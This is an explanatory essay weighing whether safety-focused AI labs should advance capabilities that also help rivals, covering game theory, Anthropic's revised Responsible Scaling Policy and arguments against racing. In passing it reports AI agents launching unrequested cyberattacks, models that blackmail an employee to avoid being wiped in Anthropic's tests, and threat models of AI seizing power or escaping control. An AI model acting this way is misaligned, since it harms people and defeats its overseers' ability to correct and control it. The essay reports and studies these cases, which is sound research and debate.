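# Should safety-minded actors advance AI capabilities that also strengthen their rivals?

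## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. They study how to make AI safer. They also make it more powerful, and much of what they learn in doing so reaches their competitors. Researchers, company heads and officials disagree about whether these companies should advance AI when their competitors also benefit. The question faces any safety-minded actor, meaning a laboratory, researcher or government that gives unusual weight to avoiding an AI catastrophe. Its rivals are the developers or states that compete with it for markets, influence or security.

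Suppose a safety-focused laboratory finds a new training method that makes its models better at everything, including programming, chemistry, planning and translation. The laboratory could use the stronger models in its safety research and sell them. It also expects its rivals to have the method within months, and some of them are less careful than it is.

Something close to this happened in 2024. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability score, gives o1-preview 135.8 points, against about 129 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released a month earlier. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scores 139.7. The top score has since risen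 by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason in this way. Reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, months before o1-preview. The release dates also do not show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI and how much it would have worked out anyway.

### Doing, releasing, publishing

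The laboratory with the new method has three decisions to make, and people can easily argue about them as if they were one. It must decide whether to do the work and, if it does, whether to release a product built on the result or keep the model in-house. It must also decide whether to publish the method.

In its early years, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made different choices about research, publication and deployment. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company did research to make its models more capable because it wanted strong models to study, but it generally did not publish that research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it commercially. It began deploying Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had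 narrowed.

OpenAI has also treated building and releasing a model as separate matters. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, since rewritten, the company committed not to deploy a model that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development, regardless of its deployment plans.

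A company can even sell more while doing less capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their worked example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

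Companies can publish results as well as training methods. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", a disadvantage he thought worth accepting for the sake of shared safety measures. The figures show competitors how much progress OpenAI has made, but not how to match it. A published training method would show them how. A released product reveals more than the figures but less than a published method. These channels also work at different speeds.

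### Who is choosing

A laboratory's leaders control all three decisions, within the limits set by investors and customers, but they do not control anyone else's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for pacing, which means slowing development so that safety work keeps up. The opposite is racing, which means developing as fast as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sorts pacing measures by who would have to act. A company can give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work without asking anyone's permission. Limits on the rate of progress need agreement among companies, and some forms of agreement are legally difficult without government support. Dealing with authoritarian states is a job for governments.

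An individual researcher usually has a narrower choice. An employee can pick some projects over others, or resign, but managers decide what the company releases and publishes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that long before founding a company, he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". A researcher also has to ask who would do the work otherwise, because if a colleague would make the same discovery a month later, staying away delays it by a month.

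Researchers can also act as a group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it. They have a great deal of say over what their laboratories do, but they were asking for something they did not think a laboratory could do by itself.

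A government can fund capability work, forbid it, or restrict what leaves the country. It can bind every laboratory on its territory at once, so it could in principle settle a race between two domestic companies by law. It has no such power over foreign states, so its position toward them is much like that of a laboratory facing its competitors, except that it must consider military security as well as trade.

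### Capabilities, spillover, lead and shared hazard

General capabilities are what AI systems can do across many tasks, as opposed to how reliably they do what their makers intend. Anthropic describes capabilities research as work to make AI "generally better at any sort of task". Such research includes work that makes models more efficient.

Measuring something so broad is difficult because most tests become too easy for new models within months or years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing models and tests on a single scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. The choice of measure can greatly affect how much progress appears to have been made. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, a system of rewards, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing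 code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns against relying on a measure of pretraining alone. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. A measure of pretraining alone would have missed this improvement.

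The spillover share is the fraction of one actor's capability advance that a rival also gains.

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. Nobody can observe this directly because it lies in the future, so people usually estimate it from past gaps. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Epoch AI scores at 157.3. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of about 158.6. That suggests a gap of about four months, although the margins of error on the two scores overlap. By July, however, the best score was 162.5, and the past gap is only a rough guide to how long Moonshot would need to reach that.

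A long lead can go with a high spillover share. A rival might end up with the entire advance, but only after two years.

A shared hazard is a risk of catastrophe that falls on every competitor, whoever causes it. Amodei cites a small-scale warning of one. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minor, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misguided swarm with greater abilities could take over machines across the entire internet. Such an attack could harm every AI company, including the careful ones, because they all depend on the internet.

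### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose the new training method is worth 10 to the laboratory that invents it and 6 to a rival. The units could be revenue or anything else both want. If value is proportional to capability, the spillover share is 0.6.

The inventor's absolute gain is 10, which is how much better off it is regardless of what happens to anyone else. Its relative gain is 4, the amount by which it has pulled ahead of its rival. Now suppose the rival owns more computer chips and can use the same method more widely, so that it gains 12. The inventor's absolute gain is still 10, but its relative gain is −2. An actor that cares only about its absolute gain would welcome the discovery, while one that cares only about its relative gain would prefer that nobody had made it. Most real actors presumably care about both, and formal models represent this with a weight on the rival's gain.

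The distinction became prominent in a dispute among scholars of international relations in the 1980s. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states can cooperate for mutual benefit without a dominant power over them, and that the "realist" school was too pessimistic about this. Joseph Grieco replied for the realists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that Keohane and others had misread the realist position, which holds that states without a common authority over them also worry that a partner will gain more than they do.

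### The prisoner's dilemma

Both sides of that dispute relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two actors can each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran it as an experiment in early 1950, with two colleagues who played it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

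The players are a laboratory and its rival, and each can hold back or advance. The first number in each cell is the laboratory's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Laboratory advances** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A laboratory that advances alone gets 3, because it wins customers and influence. If both hold back, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage but both have time to work on safety. If both advance, neither gains an advantage and the danger grows, so each gets 1. A laboratory that holds back alone gets 0, since it falls behind and is still affected by whatever its rival builds.

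If the rival holds back, the laboratory gets 3 by advancing and 2 by holding back. If the rival advances, the laboratory gets 1 by advancing and 0 by holding back. Advancing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both advance (game theorists say that they "defect"). Each gets 1, when each would have had 2 if both had held back.

Officials have reasoned this way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum,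 concluded that the balance favoured building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which is the top left cell of the table.

The result depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and a safety-minded laboratory might rank them differently. It might prefer joint restraint to advancing alone. If its rival felt the same, they would be playing what Jervis calls a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Joint restraint is then everyone's first choice, but it breaks down if they fear that someone will advance alone, as a hunter might leave his post to chase a rabbit. The argument for defecting also assumes that the players meet once and cannot make a binding agreement. Repeating the game can make cooperation rational, but only if both players survive to the next round.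 The political scientist Steven Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), points out that once one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three ways a rival's gain can hurt

The table does not show why a rival's advance is bad for the laboratory. There are three reasons, which need not all apply in the same case.

The rival may win the contest. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) describes competitions in which "winning is more important than doing well". Market share works this way, because one company can gain share only if others lose it. Influence over rules or standards does too, if the leader gets to write them.

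The rival may cause a shared catastrophe even if it is neither hostile nor ahead. A well-meaning competitor in third place can lose control of a system if it acquires enough capability without being cautious enough.

The rival may also attack. Scholars of war have studied this harm most, and it can occur even if no one starts out with aggressive plans. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. Britain in turn saw the growing German fleet as a weapon that could make an invasion possible. An AI system that finds flaws in software raises a similar problem, since its owner can repair the flaws or exploit them.

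The significance of the 10 and the 6 from the earlier example differs in each case. In a contest, the inventor can take some comfort from being 4 ahead. That lead does not protect against a shared catastrophe, and the inventor's own 10 may add to the danger along with the rival's 6. If the inventor fears an attack, it has to ask what the rival can do with its 6 that it could not do before, because a rival that is still behind may already be able to do a great deal of damage.

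## The case for building at the frontier

People who think advanced AI is dangerous but build it anyway usually argue that it will arrive with or without them, and that they can make it safer if they are among the leading developers. Anthropic made this argument in a 2023 statement of its views and again in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

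The argument for building at the frontier has four premises: (1) powerful AI is coming anyway, (2) a careful leader can use its lead to work on safety, (3) some safety research needs frontier models (the most capable of their day), and (4) a company with a large business has more influence over rules and norms. Anthropic has stated the first and third plainly, and it has promised to act on the second under narrow conditions. The fourth is mostly implicit. Anthropic writes about influencing others by example and advocacy, but says little about how much that influence depends on its size.

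### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and matched them with safeguards. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection, as quoted in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

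Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first category includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing its models is now a recommendation for the industry. The company's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. A July 2026 revision kept the same wording.

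Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement. First, its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the US federal government had moved slowly on safety and was prioritising competitiveness. Third, the strongest safeguards were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

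Under its old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work, possibly for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

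Anthropic calls its predicament a collective action problem. Karnofsky partly disagrees, saying that the present race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This does not quite show that the race is different, since a rival in the prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a pause. The test is whether the rival would still prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If so, an offer to hold back if others do has some chance of working, but only an outside authority can stop a rival that would rather race in any case.

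### Powerful AI is coming anyway

In 2023 Anthropic based its forecast of rapid AI progress on growth in computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and researchers had found that models improved predictably with more of it. Training still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. The company said that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the progress it expected.

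The forecast has held up well, but the people who made it had helped to start the trend they were predicting, so its accuracy does not show that the progress would have happened without them. By Anthropic's account, several of its founders worked out these scaling laws in 2019, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3, which the company calls arguably the first modern large language model.

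The claim that powerful AI will be built anyway also leaves open when it will arrive. Even if it is inevitable, it could arrive two years later if a major laboratory stayed out, and two years may be a long time for safety research.

To test the argument on one person, suppose a large laboratory offers a researcher a job improving training methods, where she would produce 100 units of work a year. If she declines, the laboratory hires the runner-up, who is 90% as productive. Her decision therefore changes the laboratory's output by 10 units a year, because the runner-up would have produced the other 90.

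This assumes that the field stays the same size. If she takes the job and the runner-up goes to a competitor, the field gains a researcher, and the laboratories together gain far more than 10. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her arrival adds a person to the field, for a gain of about 100, and a 70% chance that she merely displaces someone, for a gain of 10. Her expected effect is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37. The 30% is invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on that chance. When laboratories want every strong researcher they can find, the chance of adding to the field is high and "someone else will do it" is a poor excuse. It is a better excuse when money or computer chips limit the number of jobs.

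The same reasoning lowers the estimate of the good she could do on a safety team, where a runner-up would also be ready to take her place. If she would report a dangerous result and the runner-up would keep quiet, that difference may be her best reason to take the job, more than the work she would produce.

A laboratory is harder to replace than an employee because few organisations could take its place, but its staff, chips and customers could still move to competitors. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone today, other developers would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. If most of a careful laboratory's resources and customers went to less careful ones, the field would slow down a little and become less careful. This is a serious argument for staying in business but a weaker one for pushing the frontier forward, since a laboratory can keep most of its staff and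 customers while staying slightly behind the leader.

### A careful leader can spend its lead on safety

A laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival can, in principle, pause for almost six months without falling behind. It could use the time to test its model, fix any problems it finds and strengthen its security. Anthropic did something like this when it held back the first Claude in 2022.

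Anthropic's current approach includes a version of this idea. The company promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In February 2026 "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July the test was whether Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress.

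Anthropic has also promised to delay if it cannot yet make a strong safety case but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. This is the position of a hunter in the Stag Hunt who will stay at his post if he can see that everyone else is at theirs.

Karnofsky admits that it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks, or even how capable their models are, particularly the ones they use internally or are still training. He regards the promises about competitors mainly as a signal of intentions. A company under commercial pressure would also find it convenient to conclude that a rival was close behind, because it would then no longer have a duty to wait.

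The size of the lead also matters. If the necessary safety work takes two years and the lead is four months, using the whole lead still leaves most of the work undone. A lab also cannot rely too heavily on both this premise and the previous one. If rivals would match its work within weeks, its capability work adds little danger, but its lead is too short to be useful. A lab far enough ahead to stop for months has built something that would not otherwise exist yet.

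Karnofsky suggests that a developer could also use its lead to propose a draw. The leader in a race is often the most credible party to make that offer, because nobody can dismiss it as a loser's complaint. Amodei attempts this with his proposals for pacing, made from near the front.

A leader also has to persuade others that it will keep its word once it is ahead, and the February change made that harder. From October 2024, an escape clause in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. In this sense the promise to pause was always conditional, but many people did not understand it that way. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic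 was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In November 2026, critics signed a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

### Some safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only if the models are good enough. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models. The company acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

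A good test of the claim is a problem that Anthropic found in its own models and then largely fixed. In 2025 its researchers placed AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him, including models from Claude 4, Anthropic's most advanced family at the time.

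*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, and the models had not learned how to behave when acting on their own with software tools. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text lowered it to about 1%.

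The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Unlike in the tests, the AI had no decision of its own to make, yet these conversations produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on test-like examples. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

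Kutasov and colleagues did most of this work on Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, neither of which was at the frontier by the time they published in May 2026. Using older models even helped, because both had finished their initial training before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail tests, so that training could not have included descriptions of them. Anthropic then used the methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, with Opus 4.5 scoring zero on the blackmail tests. The researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

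Frontier models mattered more at some stages of the work than at others. The researchers found the problem in the best models of the time and needed newer ones to check that the solution still worked, but they could develop the solution on models that were months old. A laboratory somewhat behind the leaders could have done that part if it could retrain a reasonably strong model. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model could have found the blackmail but could not have tried these remedies.

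Other results make it risky to assume that a solution will carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of a method similar to Anthropic's documents and stories. OpenAI trained some models on documents about well-behaved AIs and others on documents about badly behaved ones. The two groups differed on tests similar to the documents but scored about the same in ordinary chats, and on tasks with tools neither group differed from models without the extra training. More encouragingly, OpenAI also found that rewarding models for beneficial traits improved their behaviour in seemingly unrelated situations and made them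 harder to steer toward harm.

These findings concern whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, not whether it carries over to stronger models, but the two are connected because people give stronger models new kinds of work. If safety training often fails to carry over, somebody has to test each new generation directly, which supports Anthropic's claim. Such failures would also weaken the hope that a few extra months at the frontier will be enough to make the next generation safe.

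### Commercial weight buys influence

The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is the spread of policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

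It is hard to say how much of this required a frontier company. Karnofsky helped to develop and pitch the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models but does not sell them. But Anthropic was the first to adopt it, which may have mattered a good deal to lawmakers. In Karnofsky's experience, they care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and it is much easier to require something that developers already do. If a company follows a rule and still competes at the frontier, that is good evidence that others can do the same, and a small laboratory with few customers could not provide it.

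The influence this produces is limited in that it favours measures that impose little burden. Karnofsky observes that no one has come close to passing regulation that requires specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities, as they appeared, would create agreement on stronger action, but concedes that this mostly did not happen.

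A frontier company's influence can also do harm. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy its retreat without the new disclosures that came with it. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

A company whose commercial weight gives it a voice in the debate also has investors and customers who want faster progress, which gives it reasons to say that slowing down is impractical. Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that it did not discuss incentives at all, though the company, its funders and its employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate.

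### Measuring risk against competitors

The case for building at the frontier encourages a company to ask how much danger it adds to what others are already creating. This is its marginal risk, as opposed to the absolute risk its models pose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Some allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

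If a terrorist can already get help from one model, strict controls on a second may achieve little. A company that relies on this argument must establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards to match would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are and how well their own safeguards work.

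The third holds for deliberate misuse only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since two models may have complementary strengths. With accidents, a second careless company adds to the total harm. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, for example, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second model also adds to the risk of losing control of an AI system. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

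Even accurate judgements could erode standards. This could happen suddenly, if one company abandons a safeguard and the others drop theirs to avoid a disadvantage. It could also happen gradually. If ten companies each accept an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk, which each considers negligible, together they add about two points, a total that none of them decided to accept.

Williams and colleagues compare the argument that "someone else will do it" to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without working in his mine, but some courts hold all of them liable. The argument has the same weakness when every laboratory makes it.

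The companies reply that strict safeguards do little good if others ignore them, and that they have limited the exception. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it would relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had crossed a threshold without comparable ones, and only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If two companies both follow that last condition, they cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because only one of them can be the more protective. But a third, careless company can still lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level, and the downward spiral returns if each of the two underestimates the other's safeguards.

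Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. They think it better for a company to admit that it will not pause alone than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and must bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

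## The case for holding capability work back

The main argument for restraint is that safety work takes time, and faster capability work leaves less of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) develop this argument in detail in *Against racing to AGI*. They write about states, mainly the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match the most competent people at every kind of mental work. At first they grant what supporters of a race usually believe: AGI could come soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and others are racing for it. They conclude that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner.

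An actor races, in their sense, when its decisions about AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI first. A laboratory can do capability work without racing, but the argument still applies to the extent that its work speeds up the whole field.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "capability frontier" is the level of capability it has reached, and its "safety range" is the highest level it could develop or use safely. The developer is safe only while its frontier stays below its safety range. Capability research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the safety range. The developer also needs risk evaluation, which is the ability to measure and forecast both levels. Finally, it needs capability restraint, which is the ability to stop or slow down when the frontier is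 about to overtake the safety range.

Suppose a laboratory's frontier is at 100 and its safety range is at 120. The frontier rises by 10 points a year and the range by 6, so the margin shrinks by 4 points a year and disappears after five years, with both at 150. If the laboratory doubles the pace of its capability work, the margin shrinks by 14 points a year and lasts only 17 months.

| | Frontier rises per year | Safety range rises per year | Margin lasts | Levels meet at |
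|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No race** | 10 | 6 | 5 years | 150 |
| **Race, same safety work** | 20 | 6 | 17 months | 129 |
| **Race, safety work 50% faster** | 20 | 9 | 22 months | 136 |
| **Race, safety work twice as fast** | 20 | 12 | 2.5 years | 150 |

If AI development goes twice as fast, safety work must also go twice as fast to catch up with capabilities at the same point as before. Supporters of racing can reply that safety work will speed up, because stronger models give safety researchers better systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. But researchers would have only half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect fierce competition to pull people and AI labour away from safety.

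The disagreement is about what limits safety research. If each new generation of AI models brought a fixed amount of safety progress, however briefly researchers had it, racing would not reduce the total in this theoretical model. If progress depends on how much time researchers have to think and run experiments, racing reduces it a lot. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the blackmail problem, they did most of the work on models that were already months old, which suggests that time matters, though this is only one project.

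Racing also makes risk evaluation less useful. Suppose the laboratory's tests can be wrong by 10 points, so its evaluators raise the alarm when the margin falls to 10. Without a race, the laboratory then has two and a half years to act. If it races and its safety work goes no faster, it has less than nine months.

Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, which are of little use if nobody can halt the release of a model found to be unsafe. Some other methods, such as ways of safely using a model that might be working against its owners, are reliable only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer has to be able to stop there too. Competition can also distort the tests, as the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic suggests.

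Nobody can yet put real numbers into the model. Capability is not a single quantity, and the same system may be safe when used for translation but dangerous when used for hacking.

### Dangers that safety research cannot remove

Even a laboratory that kept its own models within the safety range would leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

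- AI systems with goals at odds with human values could seize power.
- A small group could use obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed.
- People could hand one task after another to AI, each time to keep up with competitors, until they had lost control.

Technical work on making AI do what its makers intend directly addresses only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and changes in how institutions work. Legislatures cannot speed up their debates to match faster AI development. A race also encourages developers to keep their work secret, so legislators and the public know less about what they need to respond to.

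*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how an AI race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each believe they were stronger. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its computers. Some analysts worry that AI could find nuclear submarines, making a first strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but even an unfounded fear could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

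A laboratory that holds back gives governments more time only if the whole field slows down, which depends partly on how much that laboratory adds to everyone's pace.

### Does a careful newcomer speed up the field?

Critics of safety-focused laboratories say that starting one speeds up the whole field, because it attracts people and money and shows competitors what is possible. People worried about AI founded two of the field's strong competitors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2021, seven of its former employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to several former employees quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

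In November 2024, Amodei said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 employees in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service. Anthropic now has more than 5,000. Amodei said it had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. Hiring a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics clearly adds to the number of people working on AI, while hiring a senior engineer from a rival adds to it only if the rival fills the vacancy.

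Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That figure overstates how much Anthropic added to AI investment, since some of the investors would otherwise have invested in other AI companies. When computer chips are scarce, some of the money also goes into outbidding rivals for them.

It is harder to judge how much safety-minded developers have sped up the field by example. Several of Anthropic's founders led the training of GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI, and competitors learned from it how much a model could gain from size. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the rush to build chatbots later that year. If a safety-minded newcomer did speed up the field this way, it was more likely OpenAI than Anthropic. But researchers at Google had invented the transformer,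 the design behind these models, in 2017, so someone else might soon have built a similar product without OpenAI.

The overall rate of progress does not show how much safety-minded newcomers sped up AI either. The acceleration that Epoch AI found began about three years after Anthropic's founding, and reasoning models probably explain much of it. The evidence that these newcomers brought people and money into AI is good, but the evidence about how much sooner AI advanced as a result is weak.

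A newcomer can also add to safety research. In the earlier example without a race, suppose that a new laboratory makes the whole field's capability work 10% faster, so that the frontier rises by 11 points a year. If it adds nothing to safety, the margin lasts four years instead of five. If it also makes safety work 30% faster, and every laboratory uses the results, the margin lasts more than six years. Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so one laboratory could plausibly make a larger proportional difference to safety. Speeding up safety work by 10% would be enough for the levels still to meet at 150, but they would meet about five months sooner, leaving institutions less time to prepare.

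### The statement against Anthropic

Many people doubt that Anthropic's contribution to safety justifies its part in the AI race. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers complain that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, yet races to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

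In its announcement, the Center made some of the charges more specific. It said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

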